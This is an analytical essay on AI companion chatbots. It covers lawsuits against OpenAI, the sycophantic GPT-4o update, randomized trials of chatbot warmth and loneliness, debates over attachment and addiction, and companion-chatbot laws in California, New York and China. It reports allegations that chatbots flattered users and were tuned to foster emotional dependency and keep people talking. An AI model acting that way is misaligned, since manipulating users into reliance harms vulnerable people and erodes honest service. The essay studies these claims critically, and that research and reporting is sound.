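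Several lawsuits go further than the reporting. According to Fortune (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but prioritized engagement and session length over ending them. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), about another death, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep users talking and foster emotional dependency. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains that they cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it tries to manipulate users and build dependency. Texas filed its own suit that month, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over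 ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

These accusations come from legal complaints, which give only one side's case. The claims about dependency are partly inferred from the model's behavior, which can't show what its makers wanted. Reporters confirmed targets for daily use but mentioned none for session length or attachment. If such a target existed, the lawsuits may uncover it, since courts can order a company to hand over internal documents.

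### Staged warmth or a careless training signal?

One explanation is that OpenAI staged pleasant feelings because they sell. It had a team working on ChatGPT's tone, mostly to make it warmer. Altman advertised the April update as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality", and OpenAI later offered customers a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one. After August 2025, only subscribers could keep talking to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For someone who subscribed for that reason, the $20 came close to an admission fee, although it also covered practical help, such as with spreadsheets.

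The other explanation is that nobody intended users to become attached. Users rewarded replies that pleased them, training produced more of those replies, and some people bonded with the result. The April update fits this account better. The company withdrew it within days and set up a war room to find the cause, which it probably would not have needed if it had intended the effect.

People at OpenAI did choose to reward ratings and to release HH despite their colleagues' doubts. They also had earlier warnings. In 2020, when Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, OpenAI staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation before the two companies parted. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In late 2024, OpenAI also began studying emotional attachment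 to ChatGPT with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Plans written before training could help separate the explanations, because they would show whether anybody listed closeness or emotional reliance as a goal. The closest known document is the Code Orange memo, and its reported target was daily use.

An experiment could be even more informative. OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, one with users' ratings and preferences and one without, give them to similar groups for some months, and then compare how many people in each group would mourn losing their model. If the model trained without this feedback inspired as much attachment, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the tone team's work or in the human writing that every model learns from.

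OpenAI's conduct after it learned of the problem is also mixed evidence about whether it wanted users to become attached. It made GPT-5 less validating, and from September 2025 it could move an emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. This angered many of the people Wu studied. A firm set on deepening attachment would not have made these changes. But within weeks OpenAI worried that the safer model did not connect with people, and it restored some of the warmth. After that, it could not call a strong bond with a warm model an accident, even if it still did not want one.

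### Adverts, subscriptions and emotional reliance in late 2026

Turley's argument about incentives depended on subscriptions being ChatGPT's only source of income from ordinary users. That stopped being true in February 2026. OpenAI introduced adverts on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, in the same week that it retired GPT-4o, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). Extra conversations with free users can now earn OpenAI money even if those users never subscribe.

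Subscribers on the more expensive plans still pay for the product directly, and OpenAI has had trouble keeping them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that subscriber losses remained a challenge in April and that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. A company in that position has two reasons to want people to feel close to its product. Attachment would lead fewer subscribers to cancel, and it would lead free users to visit more often, giving the company more advertising to sell. Which reason matters more depends on how much revenue each group brings in.

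OpenAI also sells agents that need less conversation. In October 2026 it began rolling out Dots, which carry out tasks on their own. Fortune reported in December that Dots were now available on the $20 plan and compete with Muse, Meta's agent. An agent that books a trip while its user is asleep is closer to what Pine and Gilmore call a service than to an experience. It can still be hard to leave once it knows the user's accounts and habits, but this switching cost need not involve affection. Meta could use its existing advertising business to make money from people's attention if it put adverts in or around Muse. Its income from feeds doesn't show how it tunes Muse, though, so the same four questions would have to be asked about the agent itself.

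OpenAI now treats emotional reliance as a safety problem. Fortune reported the company's claim that GPT-5 was a significant improvement over GPT-4o in avoiding it, and in October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. From a sample of conversations, it estimated that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Of 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people, more than the highest estimate for those still choosing GPT-4o. The figure depends on OpenAI's threshold for heightened attachment, and it can't include people whose attachment doesn't show in what they type.

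Outside researchers agreed that GPT-5 was safer, with some reservations. A Stanford team working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab found GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises but still handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

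Tests like these grade the model's replies, so they can detect when a chatbot tells a lonely user to rely on it. But Rui's owner might have become just as attached to a model that passed all of them. Finding out whether users become attached to such a model would require following them over time, including after they lose it.

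## Controlled trials of enjoyment, dependence and loneliness

Chai's experiment showed that some replies bring more users back, but not why those users return. If companion firms sell experiences, people should come back because they enjoy the conversations and lose interest when the enjoyment fades. Usage figures can't show whether this is true, so researchers have run trials that randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot.

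### Varying a chatbot's warmth

The most direct test is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They made one model more or less "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed interest in the user, while the cold versions were formal and impersonal.

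A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, to add to the activations at one layer:

**new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector**

Each of the almost 16,000 training examples paired a warm and a cold reply to the same message. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. The number λ sets how much of the vector is added or subtracted. The trials used five values of λ, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (warmest).

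Written instructions can also make a chatbot warm, but users can override them by asking for a different manner. When simulated users did this, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, for £12 an hour. About nine in ten of those who started finished. The trial randomly varied how warm each person's chatbot was, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model received summaries of their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

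### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by having participants rate how likeable and engaging the chatbot was after every conversation. They measured wanting mainly through what they call separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the four weeks |
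|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 | Fell slightly for warm versions, rose slightly for cold ones |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | The gap between warm and cold stayed the same |
| Sadness at the end of the week | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

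In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was four points. About half of that change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. The warm versions lost only about three points over the month and were still ahead at the end. Their users therefore still enjoyed them, though a little less than at first, and minded the end of the conversations more.

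This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these products sell experiences. A guest who finds a theme restaurant less exciting on each visit should miss it less when it closes. Capturing attention doesn't seem to explain it either. A feed holds people by showing them something new at that moment, whereas these participants had a fixed schedule and felt sad about conversations that were already over.

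Kirk and colleagues were not convinced that a growing bond explains this. Friends and couples also become less excited by each other as they grow closer, but people in a deepening relationship usually feel better understood, and the study's participants felt less understood.

The changes were small, however, and sadness on a Friday indicates only mild wanting. Participants could not have extra sessions, so the trial didn't measure how often people would choose to return. Some may also have been sad that a paid study they enjoyed was ending (93% said they had enjoyed it). That could explain part of the general rise in sadness, but not the difference between the warm and cold versions, since participants received the same pay for both.

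Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour, and the results only partly support the questionnaires. At the end, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, and their average sadness rating was 66, compared with 36 for those who left. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. But on average, the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because the coldest version got a surprising number.

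Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Liking and wanting rose together in 45% of them, which is roughly what Pine and Gilmore would expect, and fell together in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The other 23% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. About one more person fell into that last group for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 given both a warm version and personal topics.

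These groups depend on the direction of each person's trend, so a small rise in sadness and a small fall in liking are enough to count. Some people will also land in any group by chance, so the groups don't show that 23% of users become dependent.

### How much warmth works best, and does memory matter?

Liking, sadness and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

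A firm would therefore choose much the same level of warmth whether it wanted people to enjoy its chatbot or to miss it. The results also explain how a firm could overestimate the value of warmth without meaning to. If it trains on ratings of single conversations, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up buttons, it learns what people enjoy at first but not in the fourth week.

The results for memory fit poorly with the attachment account, which predicts that a shared history should strengthen the bond. Participants easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 with the summaries and 33 without. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, but it had no clear effect on liking and little on most other measures. Twenty short chats provide little shared history, though, and someone who has confided in the same character for three years might care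 a great deal about losing its memories.

### Did the conversations improve people's lives?

People felt slightly more positive after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, two scores that Kirk and colleagues calculated from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being.

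People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the personal group was about the same and the policy group was slightly better off. Personal conversations may therefore have done no harm but taken up time that people could have spent on something better. The comparison with the one-session group is weaker evidence because that group was recruited separately.

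### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial of ChatGPT that also lasted four weeks. They asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day, and 981 people completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and subject (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as struggling to cut down.

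According to Moen's (2026) research review, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, results did not differ significantly between the nine combinations. But participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day, by their own choice, finished the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they saw less of other people.

Only the first of these results comes from random assignment. Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with. A person going through a bad month might talk to a chatbot more and feel lonelier by the end of it, even if the chatbot made no difference. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than not using it.

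The lack of a difference between conditions doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues. Each of the nine combinations had only about 110 people, compared with roughly 400 at each level of warmth in the British trial. Switching from text to voice is also different from making the same model friendly or aloof.

OpenAI's staff wrote a companion paper that analysed more than 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey responses. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Averages across a thousand ordinary volunteers could easily miss what happens to those few. (OpenAI also funded the trial, although the findings on heavy use were hardly flattering to it.)

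### Short-term relief from loneliness

Some experiments do find that companions help. Julian De Freitas, whose team also studied Replika and the farewell messages, published five studies of loneliness with colleagues in 2025. Moen reports that a companion chatbot eased people's loneliness about as much as talking with another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos did. Feeling heard explained more of the effect than how well the chatbot performed.

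In the longest of these studies, 922 people finished a week of conversations lasting about 15 minutes each. They were less lonely afterwards than the comparison group on four of the seven days. The researchers measured loneliness right after each conversation, so the results show immediate relief. They wrote that the effect of much longer use was still unknown.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 296 first-semester university students, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. One group chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to behave like a caring friend. Another texted a first-year student they didn't know, and a third wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary. But UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing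 loneliness* (2026) reports that after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely.

After the study ended, the students paired with another person were the most likely to keep up the routine. If improved mood were enough to bring people back, we would expect more of the students paired with Sam to have continued. But the human partner, unlike a chatbot, was a fellow first-year student who might become a friend on campus.

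Results for existing companion products are mixed too. Researchers randomly divided 120 severely lonely college students into two groups and had one group talk to Replika regularly, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. Replika eased their loneliness, but the students followed a detailed plan that included academic help as well as emotional support, and most customers don't use the app that way. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks of daily use had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported more effect on their relationships with family and friends, but this is only a correlation because the study didn't assign people to see it that way.

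An AI companion can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it after a month. People may reasonably pay for that relief, as they might for a hot bath. The lack of lasting change is a problem mainly for firms that promise to cure loneliness, and less so for firms that charge for a pleasant half hour.

### What happens over a year

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Of the 2,149 people who took part, 979 completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Each survey asked participants how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the previous four months.

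Folk and Dunn found that when people used chatbots more for company, they later tended to feel more emotionally isolated, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn describe the analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

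Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys of the same people show which change came first, but they don't establish that it caused the other. Someone whose marriage is failing may start talking to a chatbot in spring and feel isolated in summer, after the separation.

Moen describes a three-wave survey of 1,200 Chinese college students which suggests that a chatbot could both help and harm. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but they were also more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The benefit appeared only among students who already had strong support from other people.

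HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports a similar mixture of early comfort and later withdrawal from other people in a study led by Aalto University that covered two years. The study followed people who had chosen to use companions, so here too it is hard to tell whether the companions caused these changes.

### Disclosure and well-being on Character.AI

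In August 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a study of Character.AI users. Its preprint, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reports a survey of 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also shared their chats, 464,687 messages in all.

In one study, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, by about half a standard deviation. The gap was wider among those who used it intensively and those more willing to disclose personal information. But heavier use in general went with higher well-being.

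The purposes also overlapped. Only 12% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their relationship with a character in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Just over half of those who came mainly for entertainment did so too. People who come for entertainment can therefore end up with something like a friend, which makes it hard to separate customers buying an experience from those buying a relationship.

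The result for disclosure is surprising because people usually benefit from confiding in friends (Stanford University, 2026). Zhang and Zhao suggest that a chatbot can't confide anything real in return and may respond badly to emotional messages. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", appealing in the short term but lacking what people need for lasting well-being.

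A simpler explanation is that unhappy people have more troubles to disclose. Kirk and colleagues' trial partly tests this. Participants randomly assigned to discuss personal topics became more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than those who debated policy, but their emotional health was only 0.06 standard deviations worse. This is about an eighth of the gap in well-being between companionship users and others on Character.AI. Twenty short chats are much less exposure than many Character.AI users get, and the two studies measured well-being differently, but the comparison suggests that much of the gap existed before the conversations began.

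### How lonely users can make a harmless chatbot look harmful

This effect can be strong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely and half of them use a chatbot for company, while only one in ten of the other 800 does. Even if the chatbot doesn't change anyone's loneliness, 100 of its 180 users (56%) will be lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 people who don't use it (12%).

If the chatbot cured the loneliness of a fifth of its lonely users, 80 of its 180 users, or 44%, would still be lonely, and the chatbot would still look harmful next to the 12%. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether a product makes people lonely or attracts lonely people and helps some of them.

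Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people who were similar at the start, as *Living with AI Companions* (2026) does with two surveys of chatbot users. People who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower well-being. But the effect through reduced in-person contact was tiny, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for a person whose use was one standard deviation above average.

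A small effect could still matter if it built up over years or fell mostly on a few people. The randomised trials don't rule that out, because none of them lasted longer than a month or so. They do make a large, quick effect on the typical user's loneliness unlikely, in either direction.

### Is it attachment, addiction or neither?

Researchers in this field use "attachment" and "addiction" loosely. One study in the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defines addiction to generative AI as "excessive attachment" combined with difficulty stopping, though "attachment" is itself undefined.

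In a 2026 review in Addictive Behaviors Reports, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo tried to apply stricter definitions to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people form meaningful connections with these products, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

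In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to that figure in distress, uses the relationship as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Chatbot studies cover these unevenly:

| Sign of attachment | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to stay close | People given a warm chatbot were more interested in future AI companionship | Whether they wanted that particular character |
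| Turning to it in distress | People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more | Whether they chose it over other help, and whether it calmed them |
| Using it as a secure base | Some Replika users say it encouraged them to meet people | A trial in which having the character made people bolder |
| Distress at separation | Sadness rose in the British trial, and Replika users mourned changed characters | Whether an equally good replacement would end the distress |

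A habit is an addiction only if a person loses control over it, lets it crowd out other parts of life or carries on despite real harm. Talking to a chatbot every night for reassurance doesn't meet that standard by itself.

The review is a narrative review of a dozen studies and does not claim to be comprehensive. The records of its original database search did not survive. Its conclusion that proof is lacking does not show that nobody is attached or addicted.

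De Freitas uses stronger terms, arguing that companions are "hyper attachment objects" that may exceed human partners in some respects. According to Harvard D3, users of a general-purpose assistant felt less close to it than to the people in their lives, unlike the Replika users his team surveyed. But closeness is not one of the four signs, and people can feel close to someone without relying on them in a crisis.

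*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens users' grief over Replika's removal of erotic roleplay to withdrawal, but accepts that it may not be a diagnosable disorder. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey recruited them from companion groups on social media, where devoted users are common. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, go further and propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. They base this on early clinical observations of vulnerable people, which can reveal a danger but not how common it is.

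A weakness of the comparison with withdrawal is that people who lose a friend or a pet also feel grief, anger and distress, and nobody concludes that they were addicted. Repeated failed attempts to cut down, or neglect of work and children, would be better evidence of addiction.

### What evidence would settle it?

Researchers at Singapore Management University have developed an AI Attachment Scale with 1,259 participants and a separate scale for dependency (Research@SMU, 2026). They point out that without such scales, it is hard to know whether a study has measured attachment, dependency or plain liking.

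The attachment account depends on whether users would accept a replacement for their companion, which would take an experiment to test. Researchers could recruit people who have talked to the same character for at least a year and randomly assign them to keep it for two weeks, go without it, or switch to an unfamiliar character that is equally capable and friendly. If the new character relieved the distress of losing the old one, people had been buying a kind of conversation. People who still missed the old character would have been attached to that character in particular. Economists have already run similar experiments by paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram. Taking away a companion would need more care, given how some Replika users reacted in 2023.

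Chats are private, so researchers can't easily get the data they need without the companies' help. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) explains that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is therefore studying court documents and simulated conversations. Court documents describe how some relationships went badly wrong, but they leave out people who benefited from their companions, because those people don't sue.

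The attachment account could be right even if the doubts about addiction are justified, since a firm can profit from subscribers who would miss a character but have no disorder. But the account requires a bond with one particular character, and the trials offer little support for that. In the British trial, warmth increased people's interest in AI companionship generally, which a rival firm could satisfy just as well, and memory of past chats made little difference. The better evidence still comes from people who had known the same Replika or GPT-4o character for months or years and did not want another.

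## Laws on companion chatbots and the harm they assume

Legislators and regulators in California, New York and China have written rules for companion chatbots without waiting for long-term trials. The rules they chose show what they thought the harm was. A prompt to take a break makes sense if people spend too much time with a character, and a notice that the character is a machine makes sense if people mistake it for a human. Neither does much about emotional dependence, since someone can depend on a character they talk to for only a few minutes a day and know is a machine.

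### California's rules for adults and minors

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, along with some video-game characters and smart speakers. Because the definition depends on what a product can do, it probably also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

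SB 243 requires a firm to tell adults that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. People who subscribe to an "AI companion" already know, so this duty will rarely apply to them. If the firm knows that users are under 18, it must always tell them and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The firm also needs a protocol for handling users' suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law doesn't restrict characters that try to keep a user from leaving, or ban designing for dependence.

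In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a stricter law for minors. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), sets default limits for under-18s of one hour a session and two hours a day from 1 July 2027. Notifications and memory of past conversations will be off by default, although firms can leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add safeguards. Only a parent can change the defaults.

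Firms must also take reasonable measures to stop a character from discouraging a child from taking breaks, telling the child to return often or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The character may not ask for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship. These rules directly address the attachment account, but they apply only to children.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), so the reminder still applies in December 2026. Unless the deletion has a later effective date, the reminder will lapse six months before the new limits begin.

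### The dropped limit on unpredictable rewards

An early draft of SB 243 would have done more for adults. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Companion chatbots* (April 2025), describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging more use. The clause would have written the slot machine comparison into law. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised it for addressing "variable reward" mechanisms.

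According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the clause was meant to cover unsolicited messages such as "I miss you", as well as features that resemble slot machines. Trade groups had argued that California already had a law against deceptive bots. The committee replied in its analysis that the bill was also about "the emotional entanglement that can lead to real-world harm".

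But the clause was gone by the 4 September version. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) summarises that version without explaining the removal. Adults were left with a disclosure rule that applies only when deception is at issue.

Josh Becker, a co-author of the bill, said the slimmer version avoided requirements that were technically unfeasible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing", according to TechCrunch's *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*. He was describing the whole bill, so this may not be why the clause was dropped. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the clause would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

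A technology trade group came to support the bill after the changes, while child-safety groups turned against it (CalMatters, 2025). The paediatricians also withdrew their support (KFI AM 640, *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill*, 2025). A compromise with industry therefore seems the most likely explanation. Yet when the campaign group Tech Oversight California withdrew its support, it objected to fewer notices, new exemptions, the loss of independent audits and a delay in reporting, and did not mention the rewards clause (Haworth, *SB 243*, 2025).

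The clause was also badly drafted, because a literal reading could have covered most conversations. A chatbot's best replies always come unpredictably, and even an ordinary follow-up question encourages a response. A ban on selling random draws, such as Linky's cards, would have been much easier to apply.

### New York's daily reminder

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), firms must tell all users, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

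The notice doesn't have to suggest a break, and the law contains no rule about exits or dependence. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

Supporters of the notice expected it to do more than prevent deception. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists it under "Interrupt extended use". Alex Bores, a state legislator, accepted that users know they are talking to an AI but said they "start to treat it like it is a human". In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he argued that the notice interrupts a growing emotional attachment.

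That seems optimistic, since Replika's users mourned characters they knew were software. In Pine and Gilmore's terms, the notice is a negative cue. It may make the conversation a little less pleasant without making the character easier to give up.

### China's rules on dependence

China's regulators were the most explicit about dependence. In late December 2025 they published a draft that targeted addiction and other psychological harms from AI companions and chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*), and the measures took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

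China's draft rules applied to services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, services had to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily and avoid designs that trap them. The draft also barred firms from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Firms had to assess how dependent users were and intervene if they showed signs of addiction.

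The final measures may differ from the draft in detail, but they include a design requirement in Article 10, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. Firms must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

| | California, adults | California, minors | New York, all users | China, December 2025 draft |
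|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is a machine | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Yes | Daily, and every three hours of continued use | Yes |
| Breaks | No rule | Reminder every three hours; from July 2027, default limits of one hour a session and two a day | No rule | Prompt after two hours |
| Obstructing exit | No rule | From July 2027, no discouraging breaks | No rule | Easy exit required |
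| Designing for dependence | No rule | From July 2027, no encouraging emotional reliance | No rule | Banned as a design goal |

### A subscriber who chats for 20 minutes a night

Suppose an adult subscriber talks to the same character for 20 minutes every night, or about 122 hours a year. The subscriber has tried several times to stop and feels unable to.

In California, none of the duties related to engagement would apply, because the subscriber is an adult who knows that the character is software. In New York, the app would show this person 365 notices a year telling them something they already know, but they would never chat long enough to get the three-hour reminder. Somebody who chatted for three hours and ten minutes once a month would get 12 of those reminders a year for only 38 hours of use.

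Under the Chinese draft, the two-hour prompt would never appear either. The right to an easy exit would apply every night, but the subscriber already ends conversations easily and struggles instead to stay away the next day. Only the duty to detect dependence addresses that problem, and the firm would first have to notice the dependence. Unless the subscriber told the character about wanting to stop, their records would look the same as a contented customer's.

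If the subscriber were a 15-year-old in California, the July 2027 time limits would make no difference, but the other rules might. The app would need a parent's permission to send notifications or remember earlier conversations, and the firm would have to take steps to stop the character from suggesting that the child needed to return.

This subscriber is also very profitable. In the invented example used for Character.AI, a loyal user who chats for 20 hours a month is worth $160 to a subscription firm. One who chats for ten hours, at the same price and churn, is worth $180 because fewer hours of chat cost less to provide.

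### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's parent company to provide information about their companion chatbots, according to its announcement. The first item on its list was how they "monetize user engagement". The agency also wanted to know how they develop characters and how they test for harm before and after release, according to an FTC resolution.

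The companies' replies could provide better evidence about incentives than any of the laws. For instance, if a company has tested whether clingier characters keep more subscribers, the results would show what it knew about the effect. But the inquiry focuses on children, and its seven companies don't include Replika's owner or Chai, two of the most informative businesses.

The commission used its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. DLA Piper (2025) noted that staff often take years to collect the information, write a report and get approval to publish it.

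### The case for counting minutes

A time-based rule is easy to check because a firm's records show when a conversation began and whether a reminder appeared. An inspector doesn't need to decide what the user felt. Trade groups complained that SB 243 would let people sue over a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice. That is a reasonable argument about penalties, but it also shows how easily a user could prove a breach.

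Such rules may also reach some of the people most at risk, because the heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT trial tended to be the loneliest and most dependent. A break prompt can reach them whether or not long use caused their problems.

Time limits should also be easier to defend in US courts than bans on certain kinds of affection. According to the Senate committee's analysis, courts apply a stricter test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and a limit on session length applies whatever the character says.

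Three hours is a high threshold, however. The average session on Chai and the average day's use of Character.AI are both well under that, so a typical user of either would never see the reminder. The one-hour limit for minors in California is stricter, and Microsoft's 30-minute limit for XiaoIce was stricter still.

The bigger weakness of time limits is that a firm can comply with them and still profit from dependence, because it can keep subscribers without long conversations. The limits are therefore much better suited to the attention economy than to a business built on attachment, and they may reduce computing costs for firms that charge a flat fee.

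### Should a law judge attachment?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to SB 243's rewards clause partly because it doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify preventing "all users, especially adults, from experiencing chatbots in this way". Adults are free to form other attachments that are hard to give up, such as to dogs, and many companion users say their chatbot helps them. A regulator who treated every strong bond as a harm would override these users' judgement, even though trials have found little effect on well-being in either direction.

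Dependence is also hard to measure, because no agreed score distinguishes users who cannot stop from those who don't want to. A firm that has to detect dependence must analyse its users' most private conversations, and it could use the same analysis to find out who would pay the most to keep a character.

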